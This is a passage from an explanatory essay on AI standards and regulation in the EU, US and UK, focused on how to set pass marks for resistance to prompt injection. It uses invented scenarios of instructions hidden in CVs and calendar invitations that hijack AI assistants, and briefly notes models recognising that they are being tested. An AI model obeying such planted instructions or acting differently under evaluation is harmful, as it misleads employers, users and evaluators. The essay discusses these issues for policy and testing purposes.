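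On 2 December, the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) described the quality management standard as the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act and said that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this presumption to 14 October. The cybersecurity and risk management standards had not reached that stage. The risk management standard went out for comment in the same month (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

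Existing certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 do not bring the same benefit. The Commission examined the standard and rejected it for Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk and its management system has a different objective.

CEN-CENELEC's draft of the new standard defined quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which is narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out customer expectations. A provider of the applicant-ranking program would have to set up procedures for design, testing, supplier control, incident reports and system changes. The provider should then know that it has to meet Article 15 and keep records of how it tried, but the standard doesn't set a limit on how many hidden instructions may succeed.

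According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith's newsletter article on the draft, the management system must also cover what the provider does where harmonised standards don't fully address a requirement. These gaps currently include all of cybersecurity.

### When the standard leaves the pass mark to the provider

Suppose the Commission eventually cites a cybersecurity standard, and a national market surveillance authority tests the applicant-ranking program. Its laboratory hides instructions in 1,000 CVs, and 80 of them push an unsuitable candidate up the list. The success rate is 8%, with a margin of less than two points. What this proves depends on how the standard is worded. (The numbers and the clauses are invented.)

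| The cited standard requires | The provider has | The authority still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2% in a stated test | A test report with 1.5% | That it followed the stated test and got more than 2% |
| An acceptance criterion that the provider sets and justifies | A limit of 10%, three pages of reasons, and a test report with 7% | That the reasons are inadequate, or that 10% isn't appropriate for hiring |

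In the first row, the authority's result probably settles the matter. In the second, the same 8% falls within the provider's own limit, so the authority has to challenge the three pages instead. It could present evidence that competing products allow 3%, that a stronger filter costs very little, or that the harm to rejected applicants is serious. The provider could reply that its competitors used an easier test, and the earlier comparisons of attack success rates suggest it would often be right.

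The authority makes the first decision. It can demand the provider's technical documentation and test the system, and it can see the source code if the documentation and tests don't settle the question. The provider can challenge the decision in a national court, which may ask the Court of Justice of the EU what Article 15 means. In effect, officials and judges would set the pass mark one product at a time, after the product is on sale, based on evidence from whichever experts the parties hired. A provider found not to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

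An authority may also conclude that the provider followed the standard but the standard itself is inadequate. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity, so providers and authorities must again work out what "appropriate" means without that standard.

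### Would the Commission cite such a standard?

The Commission and CEN-CENELEC have agreed on a checklist for assessing standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", that its tests should be reproducible, and that its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion can't apply literally to EN 18286, since Article 17 is about the company, but it applies well to cybersecurity.

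That checklist is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets each provider choose its own limit, or with Principle 3 of CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, which lets a provider justify a substitute measure in writing. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements. The checklist doesn't resolve this conflict, so Commission officials may reject the finished cybersecurity standard for the same reason, or accept it because no laboratory could supply the reproducible tests that a strict reading would require.

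### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't match the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no citation of a suitable harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal expected within a reasonable time. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial online copy of the Act, the Commission should take into account any delay caused by a standard's technical complexity before it steps in.

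Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they put more pressure on providers to follow them. A provider that doesn't must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans at that stage to write any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This fallback solves the problem of a slow or divided committee, but it helps much less when a test method is missing, because the Commission's officials would have to draw on the same research as the committee.

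### The pyrite case

A dispute over crushed stone helped clarify the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and the repairs cost about €1.55 million. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to treat the harmonised standard for such stone.

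In its 2016 judgment, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, even though a private body wrote the standard. The Court can therefore interpret the standard. It also said the Commission must monitor the drafting and check the result.

On the builder's claim under Irish sales law, the court ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality. The standard's test methods also did not limit how the builder could prove a breach of contract.

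The judgment concerned older legislation on construction products, but its reasoning would probably apply to AI too. Suppose an employer sues the provider of the applicant-ranking program because hidden instructions got unsuitable people hired. The presumption of conformity helps the provider against the market surveillance authority, but in the contract case the employer can still rely on any test the national court will accept, including an adaptive attack that the standard doesn't mention, even if the program meets the standard.

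### Who may read the standard

If standards form part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them for free. Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them about toys. The Commission refused because of copyright. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because the standards had legal effects and citizens need to know the law. It didn't decide whether copyright can protect standards.

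So anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286. Before the citation, the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft cost at least €149.80.

The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This argument follows from the judgment's wording, but in practice it means the public gets free access to the text only after the time for changing it has passed. Outsiders can comment during the enquiry, but to object to the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282, they first have to obtain the draft.

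The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the committee. The Commission replied that it had no list of the experts' employers, but pointed to a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents were more than half of the experts. The answers don't show whom the consultants among them work for. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more open.

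### General-purpose models

The language model inside the email assistant comes under separate rules. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties. General-purpose model providers have a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it.

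For models with systemic risk, the code requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test itself, and doesn't come from a bug or a bad scoring rule.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** somebody else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.

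This is closer to the language of measurement than anything in the two European security documents. A reviewer can check reproducibility by rerunning the evaluation, and can look for failures of internal validity in the transcripts. External validity is much harder to show, and a developer can promise it in good faith but be unable to demonstrate it. None of the 19 studies of loss of control described earlier did well on it, and it is weakened further when a model recognises that it is being tested.

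The code also leaves each developer to define its own criteria for acceptable risk and its own security goal, which must specify the attackers the developer intends to withstand. The code names some of these attackers, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

The code has less legal weight than a cited standard. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code can still rely on it to show how it complies, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

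Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers. It can also request information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Court of Justice can review its fines. A dispute about whether an evaluation was good enough would therefore start with the Commission, not with 27 national authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

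Interpreters of the code have started with its organisational commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk and provides a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for external validity will be harder to write.

### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the Official Journal citation for AI. NIST's guidance on AI does not bind companies by itself, but it acquires force when someone with authority or money refers to it.

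The clearest case is federal agencies, which must by law follow NIST's mandatory standards. One of those standards requires controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. If NIST finishes its control overlays for AI agents, the government could require agencies to use them in the same way.

Contracts can make these documents binding on companies. NIST wrote SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for protecting sensitive government information, as recommendations. The Defense Department then added a clause to its contracts that requires suppliers to implement them. A supplier that falsely claims to have done so can face a fraud case under the False Claims Act. A bank could similarly write a NIST document into its purchase contract with the email company. The document's requirements would then be binding, but if it has no pass mark, the bank and the email company could still disagree about whether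 the assistant met them.

State laws refer to standards in several ways.

| Law | What it refers to | What the reference does |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | The latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised risk framework | Gives a defence to a company that substantially complies and finds its violation through internal review |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | The latest version of NIST's AI risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | Forms part of a defence for a company that finds and corrects its violation |
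| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | National and international standards and industry best practices, without naming any | Makes large developers publish how they incorporate them |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

Colorado's legislature postponed its Act in 2025 and took up proposals to replace it, so a company should check the text in force before relying on that defence.

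The Texas and Colorado references are the strongest in the table because following the named document can protect a company from liability. Both refer to the latest version, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in either legislature. The EU cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, and needs a new citation for the next one. This is slower, but providers know exactly which text applies.

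The NIST documents are still not tests, even when a law refers to them. The generative AI profile is a long list of suggested actions, and a Texas court would have to decide whether a company that took most of them "substantially complies." In California, a developer must follow the framework it has published and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses which standards go into that framework, so it has the same incentive to be vague as a developer in Illinois.

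### The British route

In January 2025, the UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, after asking for views on a draft the year before. It had said from the start that it wanted to use the code as the basis of a global standard. ETSI, a standards body, then developed the code into EN 304 223.

This gave the code a much wider audience but no legal force. British companies don't have to follow it, and the AI Act doesn't refer to it.

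Part of an earlier British code became law. In 2018, the government published 13 security guidelines for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and since April 2024 it has been illegal to sell most such devices in the UK without meeting three requirements. Manufacturers can't use universal default passwords, and they must publish how to report security problems and how long they will supply security updates. The regulations let manufacturers show compliance by meeting named provisions of the ETSI standard.

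The three requirements correspond to the first three of the 13 guidelines, but the third was weakened when it became law. The 2018 code called for manufacturers to keep software updated, while the law only requires them to state how long they will do so. An inspector can check all three requirements in a few minutes using a device and a website. The government left the other ten guidelines voluntary, including the one on making devices resilient to outages.

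## Should standards be written before the measurements are ready?

Standards bodies have good reason to write requirements for permissions, logs and disclosure now, because an assessor can check them without measuring how a model behaves. A pass mark for resistance to attack is harder to defend today. Buyers could trust a mark that goes out of date within months, and a technical committee may be the wrong body to choose it.

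A hypothetical attack can show how well each approach would work. In April, a researcher publishes a new way to hijack email assistants by hiding instructions in calendar invitations. It works on most products, including certified ones.

### The case for writing now

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue for writing standards now. Bisconti has a stake in the process through his work on a new standard in JTC 21, the European committee on AI (StandICT.eu, *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*).

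Supporters of writing standards now acknowledge that current evaluation practices are immature. But they argue that without a standard, every provider has to invent its own way to prove that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge evidence in an unfamiliar form. Common test conditions and a common format would at least let a buyer compare five email assistants.

Bisconti and Galisai also redefine reproducibility, because these systems can't be expected to produce identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random seeds for a first measurement, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the result changed. If the assistant obeyed 2% of planted instructions at first and between 1.5% and 3% afterwards, the laboratory would report that range too.

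Process requirements can also limit the damage from well-known failures. Bisconti and Galisai want logs that record which tools a system used, with what settings and what result. After the April attack, a company with such a log could search for actions that followed a calendar invitation and warn the affected customers. If the assistant also needed approval to send mail, fewer customers might be affected. Even with both measures, the attack would still work and the certificate would still be valid.

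Drafting a standard can also reveal which measurements are missing. Under one of Bisconti and Galisai's proposals, providers would publish which functions their tests cover, which interactions nobody has tested yet, and a schedule for filling the gaps. A provider that had listed calendar invitations as untested in January would have given buyers a useful warning, but it would also have alerted attackers to the gap.

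NIST made a stronger claim in its 2024 plan for AI standards, which, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), listed measurement methods and metrics among the subjects "urgently needed and ready for standardization". The need seems urgent, but NIST's later work on testing, described below, suggests that the methods and metrics were less ready than NIST claimed.

Companies also want to know what the law expects of them. CEN-CENELEC reported that Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told a conference in July 2025 that harmonised standards give developers legal certainty. That certainty depends on how precise the standard is. Bisconti and Galisai themselves warn that a standard that is vague about which legal provisions its requirements satisfy weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

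### The case for waiting

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) see significant ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that better ways of measuring AI risk would reduce the need for large safety margins.

The margin could be large. In the earlier invented comparison of five laboratories, the results had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a regulator who wants 95% confidence that a product's true rate is below 3% has to require a measured rate of about 0.2%, and many products whose true rate is below 3% would fail.

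A standard can also make a bad metric hard to replace. Yu and colleagues contrast AI safety scores with mature measurement sciences, which require proportionality, consistent behaviour across settings, and calibration that others can trace. Safety scores rarely come with evidence of any of these. Once a score is in a standard, companies build contracts and products around it, and those that have paid to meet the standard have a reason to defend it.

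In 2004, NIST's guideline on electronic authentication, SP 800-63, included a formula for estimating how hard user-chosen passwords were to guess. The first character counted for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, and each one after that, up to the twentieth, for 1.5. A rule requiring capital letters and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits. A nine-character password under that rule was therefore rated at 25.5 bits, or about 47 million guesses. But "Password1" satisfies the rule, and an attacker would try it almost immediately.

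NIST presented the formula as a rough rule of thumb, and its author, Bill Burr, had little data on real passwords. Many organisations adopted the rules about capitals and digits anyway. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues tested the formula by attacking large collections of leaked passwords and concluded that it wasn't a valid measure of security. NIST advised against such rules in 2017, and Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had written. The payment card industry's 2022 security standard still required both letters and digits.

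The same 2004 guideline also relied on systems to limit wrong guesses, and that part is still sound. A limit on guesses restricts every attacker, while the formula depended on predicting what users would choose. Limits on an agent's permissions have a similar advantage over a score for its behaviour.

An early standard can also reward compliance over security. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warns that a company could meet every requirement of a standard on biased data and still cause harm. Hallensleben says in the same report that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

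Adding a numerical limit doesn't necessarily help. If a standard limited the success rate on a fixed list of attacks that included no calendar invitations, every certified assistant would still pass after April. A company with a small security budget would also have a reason to spend it on the listed attacks, because it could lose its certificate by failing those, while blocking malicious invitations wouldn't improve its test result.

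Waiting for better measurements would leave companies with no agreed duty to keep a log or warn anyone when the April attack came. The wait could also be endless, since attackers will keep inventing new methods however good the measurements get. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for pass marks than for process requirements.

### Is the pass mark a technical question?

Better measurement wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy", which appears in the same sentence as its requirement for cybersecurity. One example is an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. The disease is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. A developer therefore has to decide how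 much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

The right threshold also depends on how people use the program. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say a program that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. They also ask whether to compare a program with the average person or the best one.

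Comparing the email assistant with people works less well for hijacking, because an attack that succeeds once may work on every customer's copy of the assistant, while a trick that fools one employee won't fool all of them. An employer could still reasonably ask whether the assistant obeys planted instructions more often than employees fall for phishing.

In *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, a set of slides from Danish Standards, Hilding and Fischer (2024) assign the political decisions to legislators. But the AI Act settles only some of them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislators and the Commission set the risk levels and the criteria for each. Providers of high-risk systems then have to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

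This puts standards bodies in a difficult position, which *Standardised bias?* describes for questions of bias. They arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the open questions themselves, and they may never find agreement between groups with opposing interests. In practice they tend to avoid the problem. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), they confine rights and ethics to technical reports that contain no requirements.

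Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave the main choices to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) recommends that robustness standards let providers select relevant tests and thresholds. Providers know their products best, but they also pay for stricter security and don't bear all the harm when security fails.

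Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and that separate documents set the limits for each sector. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Their approach seems better than a single limit for all sectors, though a sector committee has no more democratic authority than a general one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work", which is as much a problem for a parliament as for a committee. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each kind of task.

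Whoever sets a limit also needs some control over the test, as the EU found with diesel cars. Its legislators limited nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre, measured in a laboratory. When the European Commission added a road test, it initially allowed 2.1 times the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax the limit. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case.

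A legal limit on hijacking would have the same problem in April. Once laboratories added calendar invitations to the test, an assistant that had scored 1% might score 15%, although neither the assistant nor the law had changed. The regulator would have to take most products off the market or temporarily relax the limit. Either decision would be unpopular, but a public authority would at least have to make it openly and defend it.

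### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory objects to leaving such choices to JTC 21 partly because of who sits on the committee. JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of members, so the campaign group searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who took part.

| Who they represent | People found | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
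| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group concluded that companies and consultancies made up 55%. It saw no reason to assume that the self-reporting was biased. That seems too confident, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said the committee had more than 200 experts. A year later, the Commission cited the questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

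These statements conflict less than they seem to. Companies have 38% of the people if the consultants in the table count as independents, and 55% if they count as industry. An outsider can't tell which count is fairer, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

The number of members may matter less than who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the text. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

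The committee's defenders point to its openness. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, says standards draw legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake in them, though he admits this has practical limits. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation yet in European AI standardisation and has a group on inclusiveness. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management.

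The European Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. The objection is serious for a standard on hijacking, since some of the people who know most about the attacks work for those companies.

Large companies don't always get their way, either. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the European standard on quality management. The committee wrote its own standard instead, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

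Secrecy is the harder criticism to answer. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but noted that the Court of Justice hasn't decided whether the public interest requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. If a draft limit on hijacking rose from 1% to 5%, the public couldn't find out who had asked for the change.

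### Designs that leave room for change

Drafters have several ways to publish something early without fixing it for years. The table applies four of them to hijacking. (The clauses are invented.)

| Design | What the text would say | What happens after the April attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | A proposed test for hijacking, open to comment | NIST adds calendar invitations to the next draft | Nobody can rely on the text, because the final standard may differ |
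| Technical specification | Test emails, web pages and files, and report the success rate | The committee adds invitations at the next review, unless it amends the text sooner | The requirements may change soon after companies have adapted to them |
| Fixed method with an updated test set | Run the current set under a stated attacker budget | The maintainer adds the attack, and products have to pass by a set date | A product can stop conforming although nobody has changed it |
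| Staged release | Begin with 100 customers and no permission to send, then expand if monitoring finds no hijacking | The company goes back a stage | The launch date is uncertain, and early customers carry the risk |

NIST began its zero drafts pilot project in March 2025. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, revises the draft in response to comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. People can comment by email without joining a national delegation, which partly answers the complaint about committees. But NIST decides what goes into the draft, and whoever supplies the first text has an advantage in later negotiations.

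The first zero draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. The formal process starts only after NIST finishes revising the draft, so it's too early to say whether this route saves time.

NIST limits the project to topics with a "science-backed body of work". The second draft covers testing, but NIST says it won't focus on specific methods. That scope is hard to reconcile with the 2024 plan, which listed measurement methods as ready, and it makes a zero draft with a detailed hijacking test unlikely for now.

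A technical specification goes further, because companies can conform to it. ISO normally reviews one within three years, compared with five for a full standard. Three years is still slow for this subject, since the attacks from the 2026 hijacking competition had lost most of their effectiveness against some newer models within a year. In the EU, a technical specification also can't become a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

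Updating the test set could be a faster way to respond. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require libraries of realistic threats and periodic updates to them. The standard would fix how many attempts testers get, who judges the results and how to calculate the rate, while someone else maintained the attacks. Sport already does this with the World Anti-Doping Code, which stays in force for years while the list of banned substances changes every January.

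Letting a maintainer change the test after a standard is published would create legal uncertainty, because the EU cites a particular edition and the change would in effect alter what the law requires. Dated versions of the test would help. For example, new products might have to pass version 7 from July and existing ones from the following January. Until January, a certified assistant could remain open to a published attack. A shorter transition would protect customers sooner but give companies less time to fix their products.

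The maintainer would also have a lot of power, because adding one attack to the test set could make a competitor's product fail. If the large providers paid for the test set, the arguments about committee membership would start again over the test set.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest staged release when nobody knows the right threshold. Staged release suits accidental failures better than attacks. A criminal has little reason to attack a product with 100 customers, so a first month without attacks is weak evidence about what will happen when it has a million.
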